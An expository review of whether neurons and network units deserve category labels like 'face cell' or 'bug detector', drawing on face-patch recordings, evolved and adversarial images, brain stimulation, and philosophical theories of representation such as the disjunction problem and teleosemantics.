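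Electrodes inside the skull recorded the first face-selective signals in people. In 1997, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun used functional MRI to locate the fusiform face area on the underside of the temporal lobe. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which reflect the combined activity of many neurons, so an area could prefer faces even if few of its cells did. Recordings from single neurons in the fusiform region of two people suggest that most of them do respond selectively to faces. In *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease* (2025), 161 of the 179 neurons that responded to pictures met the test for face selectivity. However, the test counted any change in firing that recurred at the rate at which faces appeared, so a neuron that fired less to faces could also pass.

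The label "face cell" is fairly accurate for responses to ordinary photographs. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* (2025) reports recordings from the face patches of four monkeys that saw 700 varied photographs, most without a prominent face. On average, the cells in each patch responded most to the photographs with prominent faces. The selectivity measure, *d*′, is the difference between the mean responses to two groups of images, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. Its average ranged from 1.46 in one monkey to 3.71 in another.

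These figures translate into hit rates if the responses to both groups follow normal curves with the same spread. With a threshold halfway between the two means, a *d*′ of 1.46 gives a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 23%, and a *d*′ of 3.71 gives 97% and 3%. If 5% of photographs contained a prominent face, the precision would be about 15% in the first case and 62% in the second. The statistical reading therefore suits some face cells much better than others, even without images designed to cause errors.

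### Images evolved to excite face cells

No experiment can test a cell on every image. As Kreiman points out, there are about 10²⁴'⁰⁸² possible grey-scale pictures of just 100 by 100 pixels. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, therefore used a closed-loop search, in which the cell's own responses determine which images the monkey sees next:

1. An image generator, which is a trained network, produces a set of pictures that at first look like noise.
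2. The monkey looks at the pictures while an electrode records the firing of one neuron or a few neighbouring ones.
3. A genetic algorithm keeps the pictures that drew the most spikes and introduces variations.
4. The monkey sees the new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

Like the evolutionary search for fooling images, this method uses only the output and needs no model of what lies behind it.

The researchers chose their face cells with a selectivity index, (*r*_f − *r*_n) / (*r*_f + *r*_n), where *r*_f is the average response to faces and *r*_n the average response to other objects, both after subtracting the cell's background firing. A cell that responds three times as strongly to faces as to other objects scores 0.5, and the researchers required a higher score. The index exceeds 1 if other objects reduce a cell's firing below its background level. The researchers also left out a patch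 further back in the brain, because many cells there have high scores but are known to respond to a single eye.

One cell had an index of 1.18. Its firing rate rose above background by 26 spikes per second for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and 64 for the artificial images evolved for it, and fell 4 below background for objects. The cell is a poor example of a response to something that isn't face-like, because when people described its evolved image in one word, their most common answer was "face" (19%), followed by "monkey" (16%).

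The argument against the label relies on the whole set of 39 images evolved for face cells, which activated those cells about as effectively as photographs of faces did. People saw each image for a fifth of a second in most of the six experiments. The table shows two of the results.

| | Photographs of faces | Faces redrawn by the generator | Images evolved for face cells | Images evolved for other cells | Photographs of objects |
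|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who said the image contained a face | 94% | 84% | 19% | 11% | 5% |
| Average rating of face-likeness, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The second column controls for image style. The generator cannot produce realistic photographs, so people might fail to see a face in an evolved image only because of its style. To test this, the researchers took real photographs of faces and searched for the closest images the generator could make. People still recognised most of these as faces, so the style explains only part of the low scores.

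As with the fooling images, people's answers depended on how the question was asked. When they had to pick one of five categories, including "face", they chose "face" for 44% of the images evolved for face cells. Only 19% said yes when asked directly whether there was a face. When asked to click on the mouth, people scattered their clicks almost as widely as they did on photographs of objects.

People gave photographs of monkey faces an average face-likeness of at least 3, far above the 1.6 for the evolved images. This is evidence against the possibility that the evolved images show monkey faces that people don't count as faces, even though the cells were monkeys' cells and "monkey" was the most common one-word description, at 14%. It is harder to rule out that monkeys themselves see faces in these images, as Bardon and colleagues acknowledge, because the monkeys' perception of them wasn't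 tested.

Bardon and colleagues conclude that face cells respond to visual features that tend to accompany faces. If people's judgement is the right standard for what counts as a face, this result refutes the strict reading for these cells, but not the statistical reading. Across 131 ordinary pictures of faces, animals and objects, face cells tended to fire more for pictures that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. The images found by the search fall outside the population of ordinary pictures, as does Kreiman's smeared image for AlexNet's Labrador output. Bardon and colleagues add that the cells may still serve to detect faces, which recordings of this kind cannot test.

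### Objects with illusory faces

Unlike the evolved images, an object that happens to resemble a face is something a monkey might well see in ordinary life. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, showed eight monkeys 100 pictures of objects in which people see a face, along with 100 matched pictures of the same kinds of object in which people don't. The researchers recorded from 371 sites in the central and anterior parts of the inferior temporal cortex, and classed 235 of them as face units because their *d*′ for real faces over objects was above 1.

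The face units modestly preferred the illusory faces, with an average *d*′ between illusory faces and matched objects of 0.30 at the central sites and 0.53 at the anterior ones. Sites that were more selective for real faces also tended to prefer illusory ones more strongly, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.61. So far, these results fit cells that detect anything face-like.

But the cells did not respond more to the objects that looked most like faces. People had rated 200 such pictures from 0 to 10 for how easily they could see a face in them. On average, these ratings explained about 0% of the variation in a central face unit's responses and about 2% in an anterior unit's. Predicting the ratings from all the recorded sites in a region combined explained only 2.5% of the variation for the central region and 6.7% for the anterior region, although the data were reliable enough to allow 61% and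 78%.

This is compatible with the correlation of 0.44 (about 19% of the variation) that Bardon and colleagues reported, because their pictures ranged from chairs to real faces, whereas Sharma and colleagues compared illusory faces only with one another. A cell can distinguish faces from furniture quite well and still carry almost no information about which of two power sockets looks more like a face.

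To find out what the cells were responding to, the researchers cut the pictures into quarters. They either shuffled the quarters, which destroys the arrangement of two eyes above a mouth, or showed each quarter alone. The table shows what share of the cells' original preference for illusory faces over matched objects remained.

| | Central face units | Anterior face units | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
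| Quarters shuffled | 37% | 57% | 15% |
| Only the quarters with "eyes" | 75% | 78% | 16% |

The figure for people's ratings of shuffled pictures includes only those who said they had never tried to reassemble the pieces mentally. Their ratings depended on the arrangement of the parts, but most of the cells' preference remained without it. An "eye" here is an ordinary part of an object, such as an egg yolk, and people gave these parts an average rating of only 1.1 out of 10 when shown them alone. Shuffling reduced the cells' preference more than showing the "eyes" alone did, perhaps because it creates new arrangements that interfere with the response. The "eye" quarters did not explain about 20 to 25% of the preference, which could reflect a face-like arrangement, but also other combinations of parts or the shape of the whole object.

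Vinken and colleagues (2023) had already argued, in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, that a cell's responses to other things predict how strongly it prefers faces. They used a network trained to classify objects, which describes each image as a list of features. For each cell, they found the weights that best turned these features into its firing rate, using only its responses to non-face objects. They then applied the same weights to pictures of faces and compared the predicted preference for faces with the real one. Sharma and colleagues did the same for illusory faces, and the predictions correlated with the real preferences at 0.71 for central sites and 0.76 for anterior ones.

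If a cell's responses to shoes and clocks predict its preference for faces, the features it uses must also occur in shoes and clocks. This is strong evidence that the cell does not respond only to faces. It is weaker evidence that the features have nothing to do with faces in particular, because the network was trained on ImageNet, where many photographs include people. Such training can produce face-selective units like conv5_151. A cell's weak responses to round objects may therefore have led the model to give weight to a feature that is mainly useful for faces.

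### Arrangement, context and timing

Other results suggest that face cells depend on more than separate parts. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022) review evidence that cells in the middle patches respond less to upside-down faces and are tuned to the layout of a face's features. Sharma and colleagues mention a study in which a cell's tuning to one feature was twice as strong when the other features surrounded it in a face-like arrangement.

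Waidmann's own experiment, however, supports the importance of parts. The researchers exchanged eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between photographs of ten monkeys and recorded 208 face-selective neurons in two anterior patches. Most neurons' responses depended on a single part. One neuron responded mainly to one monkey's eyes, whatever mouth, head or body came with them. Differences between eyes explained 38% of the variation in its responses, compared with 2% for mouths. Some neurons kept responding to their preferred feature when it took up only 0.3% of the picture.

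This shows what makes such a cell respond more to one monkey than to another. It is less informative about whether the cell needs a face at all, since all the recombined faces had the usual layout. Waidmann and colleagues also showed the parts alone, and found that some cells responded more to the parts and others more to the combined image.

Context can matter even where there are no facial features. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020) describes recordings from two monkeys viewing complex natural scenes. Face-selective neurons responded to the part of a picture where a body implied that a face should be, even if something else was there. This is a misfire on the strict reading, but it is sensible if the cells' function is to signal where faces are, because there is usually a face above a pair of shoulders, even if a hat hides it.

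The strongest recent evidence for a special treatment of faces concerns timing. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from face patches in three monkeys as they viewed about 1,400 objects and over 1,000 faces. The researchers used AlexNet to describe each image with 60 numbers. For each cell, they calculated the combination of these numbers that best predicted its firing, which they call its preferred axis:

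*r* = *c* · *f*

Here *f* is the list of numbers for an image and *c* is the cell's list of weights. They calculated the weights twice, once from responses to objects and once from responses to faces. If cells follow a single rule for everything, as Vinken and colleagues' work suggests, the two sets of weights should match.

At first, between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the cells followed roughly the same rule for faces and objects, one suited to telling faces from everything else. Then, within less than 20 milliseconds, the rule for faces changed while the rule for objects stayed the same. In 62% of the cells in one middle patch, the preference for faces reversed along the two main dimensions, and cells became sensitive to finer differences between individual faces. A program trained on the earlier activity failed completely to reconstruct faces from the later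 activity.

A strong response was not enough to cause this switch. On average, the cells responded 1.29 times as strongly to the 100 most effective objects as to the 100 least effective faces, but only the faces caused the switch. Some faces that were partly hidden, mixed with noise or reduced to black and white patches also caused it, despite producing weak responses. The effect was clear for human and monkey faces, variable for dogs and weaker for illusory faces.

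These results help reconcile the two views. The early response fits the account by Vinken and colleagues, and averaging over the whole response could hide the later change. The results also affect what counts as a misfire, because an image without a face may raise the firing rate of face cells as much as a face does and still not set off the change that follows a real face. Bardon and colleagues compared overall firing rates, so nobody knows whether their evolved images would have caused this change. The new finding needs confirmation in more animals, since 13 of the 15 recording sessions involved the same monkey.

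### Reading many cells together

The timing result depends on comparing many cells' responses, and the brain may need to make the same comparison. According to *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024), a face cell's response is a weighted sum of features such as the position of the eyes and the texture of the skin, and each cell has its own weights. One cell therefore gives the same response to many images.

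Suppose cell A responds with 3*a* + *b* and cell B with *a* + 3*b*, where *a* and *b* are the strengths of two features. An image with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 and an image with *a* = 2 and *b* = 4 both produce a response of 10 in cell A. They produce 6 and 14 in cell B, so the two cells together can distinguish the images. Other parts of the brain might distinguish an evolved image from a face in the same way, even if one cell responds equally to both. Bardon and colleagues allow for this possibility. However, the population of cells recorded by Sharma and colleagues predicted people's ratings of illusory faces hardly better than single cells did, which is evidence against it.

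In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tried to mislead whole populations of face cells. They altered human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look like human faces, and patches of blotchy noise to look like human faces. One method used a model of the cells, built from a network trained on ImageNet and retrained to distinguish human and monkey faces as well. The researchers fitted the network's features to the responses of 22 face-patch neurons in one monkey to about 1,000 pictures of objects. The model explained about 40% of the variation in responses to new pictures. They then changed a human face, step by step, until the model predicted the pattern of activity that monkey faces produce.

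They compared this with simpler methods, such as blending in a real face of the target category, and with adversarial images computed for 14 ordinary networks. The average (root mean square) change per pixel value was at most about 28 on the 0 to 255 scale. Replacing a human face with the most similar of 250 monkey faces would have required a change of about 53.

To score the cells, the researchers trained a program to use the recorded cells' pattern of activity to tell human from monkey faces, or faces from noise. They then checked which category the program assigned to the altered pictures. People had at least a second to look at each picture and then chose between the two categories. The table shows results for the largest changes. The controls include blurring, added noise and the targeted changes turned upside down.

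| Direction of change | Cells, best method | Cells, best control | People, best method | People, best control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% | 16% | 64% | 14% |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% | Also high | 77% | 31% |
| Noise to human face | 91% | 16% | 94% | 18% |

The first direction was the hardest, and the method based on the cell model worked best on people. It misled the kind of cells it came from only 19% of the time but, oddly, misled people much more often. In the second direction, the result for the cells means little, because blurring and similar changes also made the program answer "human". In the third direction, blending in a human face worked best. A face blended into noise is arguably a picture of a face, so neither the cells nor the people were clearly wrong.

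In all three directions, the images that shifted the cells' responses toward the target also tended to shift people's judgments. The evolved images, by contrast, excited the cells without looking like faces. One reason may be that Bardon and colleagues tried to raise the firing of one cell or small cluster as far as possible, while Yuan and colleagues looked for a whole pattern of activity typical of the target and stayed close to the original picture.

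The adversarial images for ordinary networks had almost no effect on either the cells or the people. In the third direction, they made the cells' activity look like a response to a face in 0.6% of cases, about the same as for untouched noise. These results are compatible with the small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues found, because a slight tendency to call one of two pictures more catlike need not change the category people assign to a single picture. The networks were far easier to mislead. When the goal was to turn one kind of face into the other, changes of about 1.4 to 2.1 per pixel value succeeded half the time on the networks, while people required about 23 to 27.

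### Small perturbations aimed at the brain

More recent work suggests that small perturbations can affect cells in the inferior temporal cortex more than one might conclude from Yuan's results, if researchers start from a better model. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used an adversarially trained network. On the first day, they recorded the responses of about ten sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted the network to these responses and used it to compute small changes to new photographs. They designed each change to raise the activity of one chosen site, or of a chosen combination of sites, without affecting the others. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered photographs.

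The changes were nearly invisible, but some of the effects were large. One site fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second in response to the 50 original photographs and at an average of 514 in response to the altered ones. These rates are higher than a single cell's because each site picks up several neurons at once. Activity at most other sites changed little. Across experiments with combinations of sites, the shift in the intended direction was 2.7 times the standard deviation of normal responses and 2.6 times as large as the unintended shift. The effect was smaller and less precise than the model had predicted.

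The researchers chose these sites for their reliable responses, without selecting for face cells. If the method works equally well on face cells, a photograph of a table could drive one beyond its normal range while still looking like a table. That would be a clearer misfire than a response to an evolved image, whose content is open to dispute. It would also raise the question of why nobody sees a face. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many states of the inferior temporal cortex may correspond to the same perception, though they did not test what monkeys or people perceived.

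In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) compare ordinary and robust networks more directly, but only in models. They fitted 14 pre-trained networks, as well as adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, to functional MRI data from four people who had each viewed the same 1,000 pictures. All the models predicted the responses of the fusiform face area about equally well, but the models differed sharply when the researchers added perturbations too small for people to notice. In an ordinary model, such a perturbation could move the predicted response to a face from one end of the range to beyond the other, while shuffled noise of the same strength barely changed it.

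Perturbations computed for one ordinary model rarely affected the others, although the models were similarly accurate. At most one of these conflicting predictions can be right about the brain, so most of the misfires must be errors in the models. The robust models needed larger changes, which looked meaningful. Raising the predicted response of the face area made a picture more face-like, and lowering it made the picture less so. These changes also transferred better to other models. This agrees with the finding that perturbations from robust networks can change what people report seeing. McNeal and Ratan Murty have not yet shown the pictures to anyone in a scanner, so it is not known whether the real fusiform face area would respond as predicted.

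### Brain damage, faces in noise and stimulation

Recordings show what excites face cells, but the functional reading also concerns how the rest of the brain uses their activity. Some evidence comes from people with acquired prosopagnosia, or face blindness, who lose the ability to recognise familiar faces after brain damage, usually to the underside of the brain, where the fusiform face area lies. (Most people with prosopagnosia have a developmental form, which involves no brain damage.) *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* (2013) notes that the recognition problems caused by temporal-lobe damage are consistent with the location of face cells in monkeys.

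This supports the view that people need the region to recognise one another. It is weaker support for the label "face detector", because people with prosopagnosia can usually still tell that they are looking at a face. Their deficit would fit the later part of the response that Shi and colleagues describe, in which cells distinguish individual faces. But damage rarely follows the borders of a single area, so it cannot show exactly what the fusiform face area does.

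A second kind of evidence comes from people who see faces that aren't there. In *Seeing Jesus in toast* (2014), Liu and colleagues showed people images of pure noise and told them that half contained faces. The participants reported a face 34% of the time. In other trials, they expected letters and reported one 38% of the time. The right fusiform face area responded more when people thought they saw a face than when they thought they saw a letter.

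A strong response to pure noise is a misfire by the definition used for network units. But it accompanied the same mistake in the person, as one would expect if the area's activity contributes to seeing a face. Expectation clearly played a part, since the participants had been told to look for faces. Chance patterns in the noise may also have contributed, because when the researchers combined the noise images according to people's answers, the result looked somewhat like a face. The study does not show whether the activity caused people to see faces or was a consequence of seeing them.

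Experimenters can answer that question with electrical stimulation, because it lets them produce the activity directly. In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Schalk and colleagues (2017) worked with a patient who had electrodes along the fusiform gyrus for medical reasons. They first found the sites that responded selectively to faces, then passed current through them while he looked at various objects. He reported seeing an illusory face whatever the object was, and the object did not appear to change. When they stimulated nearby sites that responded more strongly to colour, he saw rainbows.

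The patient saw a face when his face area was active, although there was no face, no face-like object and not even a face-like pattern of noise in front of him. On the strict reading, this is an extreme misfire, but the error also shows that his brain uses the signal as a sign of a face. If the rest of his brain had used it as a sign of roundness or of small dark spots, he should have seen something round or spotted. Similarly, if a short circuit rings a doorbell and someone goes to answer the door, the false alarm shows that people in the house treat the bell as a sign of a visitor.

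When a recording shows that an evolved image excites a face cell, the cell may be wrongly signalling a face or correctly signalling some other feature. Only the effects of the activity can distinguish between these possibilities, and stimulation reveals some of those effects.

The patient's experience supports the functional label for the area more than for any single cell, because the current excites many neurons at once. The current may also reach other areas through those neurons' connections, and the evidence comes from only one person. Evidence from monkeys is mixed. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating face patches distorted the perception of faces but not of other objects, while Sharma and colleagues cite work in which stimulating face cells also affected the perception of non-faces.

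Nobody has shown that the activity caused by an evolved image makes a monkey see a face. Such an image targets one neuron or a few neighbours, and if other face cells respond less strongly, that may keep the monkey from seeing one. Researchers could test this by training monkeys to report when they see a face, then comparing their reports for images evolved to excite a single cell with those for images evolved to excite a whole face patch.

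## Arguments over whether a wrong response refutes a label

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a signal with an unexpected cause misrepresents one thing or correctly represents another. Their standard example comes from the frog's eye.

### The frog's bug detector

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain. The frog faced the inside of a grey metal hemisphere, and the researchers moved small objects across it with a magnet on the outside. One group of fibres, which they called "net convexity detectors", responded to small dark objects with curved edges or corners.

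A fibre in this group responded when an object up to 3 degrees wide passed through its receptive field. If the field was about 7 degrees wide, the fibre did not respond to an 8-degree black square that entered with a straight edge first, but responded clearly when a corner entered first. The researchers also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's viewpoint, in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. It responded well when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

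These responses would help a frog find insects, and the researchers admitted they were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers". Yet the responses they illustrated were to black disks and strips, not bugs. The frog makes the same mistake, if it is one, because it leaps at any small object that moves like an insect. It will also starve among insects that keep still. The fibres hardly respond to objects lighter than the background, so they would probably miss a pale moth on dark bark. "Bug detector" is therefore wrong as a strict label, since the fibres respond to things that aren't bugs and probably miss some bugs.

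The fibre's signal may mean "bug" and be wrong about the disk, or it may mean "small dark moving thing" and be right about both the fly and the disk. Lettvin and colleagues named each group of fibres after the quality that excites it most, but that rule doesn't decide between the two readings, because a fly and a well-chosen disk both have the quality. They defended names that refer to things in the animal's world by comparing the eye to a man who watches the clouds and reports them in code to a weather station. Anyone who tested him only with flashes of light would never learn the code. This is a good reason to test cells with more than spots of light. But in the comparison, it is given that the man's words stand for clouds, while whether the fibre's signal stands for bugs is the point in dispute.

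### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory of meaning is that a signal means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why this fails. Suppose someone sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused their "cat" state, so on this theory the state means "cat or crumpled paper", and the person has made no mistake. The theory rules out every other error in the same way. In 1987 the philosopher Jerry Fodor described this difficulty, which is called the disjunction problem because each new cause adds another "or" to the meaning.

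Labels for units have the same problem. If researchers change "dog-face detector" to "detector of dog faces or flowers" as soon as conv5_2 responds to flowers, no response can ever count as an error.

The problem also affects responses that are not errors. A friend's story about a childhood dog may remind someone of a childhood cat, causing a "cat" state even though nobody has mistaken anything for a cat. Similarly, the unit in CLIP that responds to the written word "spider" has a sensible cause for its response, even though the word is not a spider.

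One remedy is to count only the causes that operate in favourable conditions, such as good light and close range. But those conditions must be described without assuming that the label is correct. If they are defined as "conditions in which only cats cause the state", the label "cat" is true by definition, and any other label could be made true in the same way. The statistical reading of "face detector" risks the same circularity, because it treats "ordinary images" as the favourable conditions.

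### Fixing the meaning by function

Another remedy uses the biological idea of a function. On the usual account, an organ's function is what earlier organs of its kind did that led natural selection to preserve them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is their function. A heart that cannot pump still has this function but fails to perform it. If signals have functions, they can also fail to perform them, which makes error possible.

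Fred Dretske began with the idea that a state *R* indicates a condition *C* if, in the right surroundings, *P*(*C* | *R*) = 1. Indication in this sense cannot be wrong, because *R* never occurs without *C*. He therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, a function it may later fail to perform.

He saw a problem with this in certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their home waters leads down to sediment with little oxygen. Oxygen kills them, and a bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water that contains it. The magnets have then misled the bacteria if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria find the sediment by following the field.

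Dretske answered that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing can represent it. Such a creature has no fixed list of nearby signs that its state could stand for instead. Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, and the list is then complete. His objection applies even more clearly to a network whose weights are fixed after training, because the set of pixel patterns that excite each unit is then fixed too. Dretske later stopped treating learning as a condition for having any content at all.

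Fodor thought that functions could not solve the disjunction problem. If all the small dark moving things in a frog's pond are flies, a frog that snaps at one also snaps at the other, and natural selection favours the behaviour equally under either description. Shapiro (1992), in *Darwin and Disjunction*, quotes him as saying that "piling on the teleology just doesn't help with the disjunction problem". Shapiro replies that biologists can explain a trait as the solution to a problem only under some descriptions. In the theory of how animals search for food, for example, what they are looking for has to be described as food.

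The more common reply is that natural selection favours a trait for the properties that make a difference. The heart's thumping always accompanies its pumping but contributed nothing to survival. This reply works for the heart but doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties of the fly made a difference. The frog responded because the fly was small, dark and moving, and the response was worthwhile because the fly was nutritious.

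### Food or a small dark moving thing

Ruth Millikan works out what a signal means by asking what its users need. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) illustrates her approach with a monkey's call. The monkeys that react to the call are its consumers, and the call means whatever situation makes their reaction appropriate. Inside the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. That system helped earlier frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so on her theory the frog's signal means "food here".

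Karen Neander instead bases the signal's meaning on what the visual system can respond to. Natural selection can favour a sensitivity only if some ancestor had it, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutrition. Ancestral frogs were sensitive to small dark moving things, so on her theory that is what the signal means. The theories disagree about whether a frog's response to the disk is an error, but they agree that a frog with certain kinds of brain damage makes an error when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

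| What causes the response | "Whatever causes it" | Millikan: food | Neander: small, dark, moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A black disk | Correct | Error | Correct |
| A large hand, after brain damage | Correct | Error | Error |

Millikan's theory has trouble with signals whose benefit has little to do with what the animal notices. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that come to enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill each dawn to see it. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at that hour, so the liking for red spreads. On Millikan's theory, their inner state means something like "fewer snorf this way", even if no living kimu has ever seen a snorf. Yet they would run towards a red flag planted among snorf. Critics also say that her theory makes meanings too specific. An infected fly does a frog no good, so on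 her theory the frog's signal should perhaps mean "uninfected food".

Neander's theory avoids both results, but it does not easily explain how an animal represents anything beyond appearances. Millikan asks how a tortoise could think there is food ahead if states can represent only what causes them. Neander limits her theory to perception, so it leaves unexplained how an animal gets from visible features to the idea of food.

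Each theory suits a different purpose. The eye's response to size, darkness and movement explains how it picks out its targets, but explaining why frogs have such an eye requires mentioning food. The word "bug" covers both the visual features and the food, which may be why people find the label both useful and misleading.

### How far training can replace natural selection

Philosophers have proposed that function can also come from learning, conditioning and the survival of some neural connections over others. Training a network resembles these processes in that the final weights are partly explained by their effects. Training changes a weight because the change is expected to lower the loss.

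The argument over food also applies to a network's "baseball" output. During training, a high "baseball" output lowered the loss only when the photograph had the label "baseball". In Millikan's approach, the output therefore represents baseballs, and its response to an evolved pattern with red stitching is an error. In Neander's, the output represents the visible pattern that training made it sensitive to, so the response is correct. The same disagreement applies to responses to the faint predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in adversarial perturbations.

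The comparison with natural selection is imperfect because selection preserves some variants and eliminates others, whereas ordinary training adjusts a single set of weights in a calculated direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on how broadly to define selection. People also choose the training labels, so the function of a class output depends on their intentions. Relying on intentions would be circular in a theory of how meaning first arises, but it is harmless in an account of a man-made program, just as a trackpad's function can come from its designer. Dretske's original condition is also too strict for networks, because a classifier makes mistakes throughout training and its outputs never indicate anything with certainty.

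Hidden units are harder to interpret than class outputs because nobody labels their activations, and some of what they do may not have affected the loss. Showing that conv5_151 has the function of detecting faces would require evidence that its response to faces lowered the loss through the layers above. Le and colleagues trained their network to reconstruct images, so the function of the face neuron they found may be to help reconstruct faces rather than to detect them. On this account, the face units that Baek and colleagues found in an untrained network have no function, however well they separate faces from objects.

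Some philosophers, following Robert Cummins, define a part's function as what it currently contributes to the activity of the whole system, regardless of its history. Experiments that remove units measure roughly this contribution. The definition's weakness is that a part that contributes nothing has no function, so it cannot malfunction. For a trained network, this definition and the historical one work best together. Training sets the standard for what a unit should do, and removing the unit shows whether it still meets that standard.

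### Whether words can describe a unit

Kreiman argues that category words are poor models of what cells do, partly because a system can separate two categories without representing either. He trained a toy network on biological cells, Labradors, fire ants, sports cars, roses and ice, then used its six outputs to tell photographs of faces from photographs of houses. A simple classifier got 86% right. With a network trained only on desks and fried rice, it got 73%. A cell that distinguishes faces from houses therefore need not represent faces.

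Kreiman's other premise is that a cell often responds more strongly to other images than to photographs of the thing it is named for. Ponce and colleagues found that synthetic images drove cells in the monkey's visual cortex as strongly as natural pictures, and often more strongly. Kreiman concludes that labels such as "this cell prefers faces" are too vague to test, and that researchers should replace them with computer models that predict the response to any image. He would call a response semantic, meaning that it reflects what things are as well as how they look, only if no such model could explain it. A cell with semantic responses might respond alike to a tennis ball and a tennis racket, but differently to a lemon, even though the lemon looks more like the ball.

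The best objection to Kreiman is that predicting a cell's responses doesn't yet explain them. A model with millions of weights might predict every response without showing which ones matter to the animal. His test for meaning also excludes too much. The CLIP unit that responds to photographs, drawings and the written word "spider" comes close to passing the tennis test, but it could never count as semantic under his definition because it is part of a computer model. Kreiman acknowledges that his toy networks are far simpler than brains, and that a lack of evidence for meaning doesn't show that there is none. His argument is strong against a label inferred from a comparison of two categories, but weaker against one that has been tested on a wide range of images and is intended only as a summary of the results.

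Olah and colleagues are more optimistic, because they think a label can be justified by passing several different tests. A wrong label would be unlikely to pass all seven kinds they used. In addition to examining weights and later units, they drew artificial curves at many angles and against many backgrounds, and found that each curve detector responded only near its expected angle and never strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. They also rotated photographs that excited one detector, and found that its response gradually faded while the detector for the next angle began to respond instead.

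The chance that a wrong label passes all seven tests depends on whether the tests are independent. Suppose a wrong label has a 30% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, it passes all seven with probability 0.3⁷, or about once in 4,600 cases. But if one wrong label in ten has a fault that none of the tests can reveal, at least one in ten will pass them all. Most of the tests can miss the same kind of fault, because they use images that the researchers already associate with the label or that excite the unit most, and these may not include an odd image that excites it moderately.

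Of the ways to check a unit's label, only reading its weights can reveal a second cause of activity before anyone has found an image that triggers it. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause in the curve detectors, though they could not explain many of the smaller weights. This check is harder in later layers, where the weights of a dog-head detector, for example, connect it to units for snouts and fur whose labels are also hypotheses.

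"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes units with several unrelated roles as a major challenge for its research programme. One such unit responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. The images synthesised for it show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so the unit does not detect some subtle property that they share. It is the best counterexample to the idea that a hidden common feature explains every misfire.

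### Whether the response is really wrong

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner (2020) suggests that misfires can have a source besides real patterns in the world and random noise. Some may come from artefacts, which are regular patterns created by the way an instrument interacts with what it measures. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn has not changed. This effect will mislead listeners who don't know about it, but those who do can use it to work out the train's speed.

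His closest mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Adding smooth waves together can approximate a signal that jumps suddenly from one level to another, but the sum overshoots the true level just beside the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower and pushes it closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot is therefore a reliable sign of where the jump is, but not of how high the signal goes. In a heartbeat recording, it could help a doctor time the beats but cause a dangerous error in setting a pacemaker's voltage.

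For a label, this means a unit's response to a perturbed image might carry real information even if it wrongly indicates the named object. To find out whether it does, Buckner recommends varying the architecture and training. A pattern that appears with many methods is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. The perturbations that Nakkiran designed not to transfer fail this test, while the standard ones do better.

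Buckner raises the main objection himself. Whether something counts as an artefact can depend on what people want to use it for, as the heartbeat example shows, so calling a response an artefact does not by itself settle whether it is an error. His clearest case from deep learning also comes from image generators, where researchers traced a checkerboard pattern to one step of the program and largely removed it. For most adversarial patterns in classifiers, no one has given an equally complete account. Until someone does, calling a misfire an artefact is a reason to investigate it but not enough to dismiss it.

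In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) examines what a failed test can show, using a distinction from the study of language and child development. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they do so because their hands are clumsy. They know enough to stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface.

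He therefore asks researchers to give networks human limits, such as a simulated retina, to give people network limits, such as a fixed list of labels, or to adapt the task to each. One study had found that people's recognition collapses suddenly when an image patch becomes slightly too small, while networks' recognition declines gradually. But the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. When Funke and colleagues let a network determine its own patches, its recognition also collapsed suddenly.

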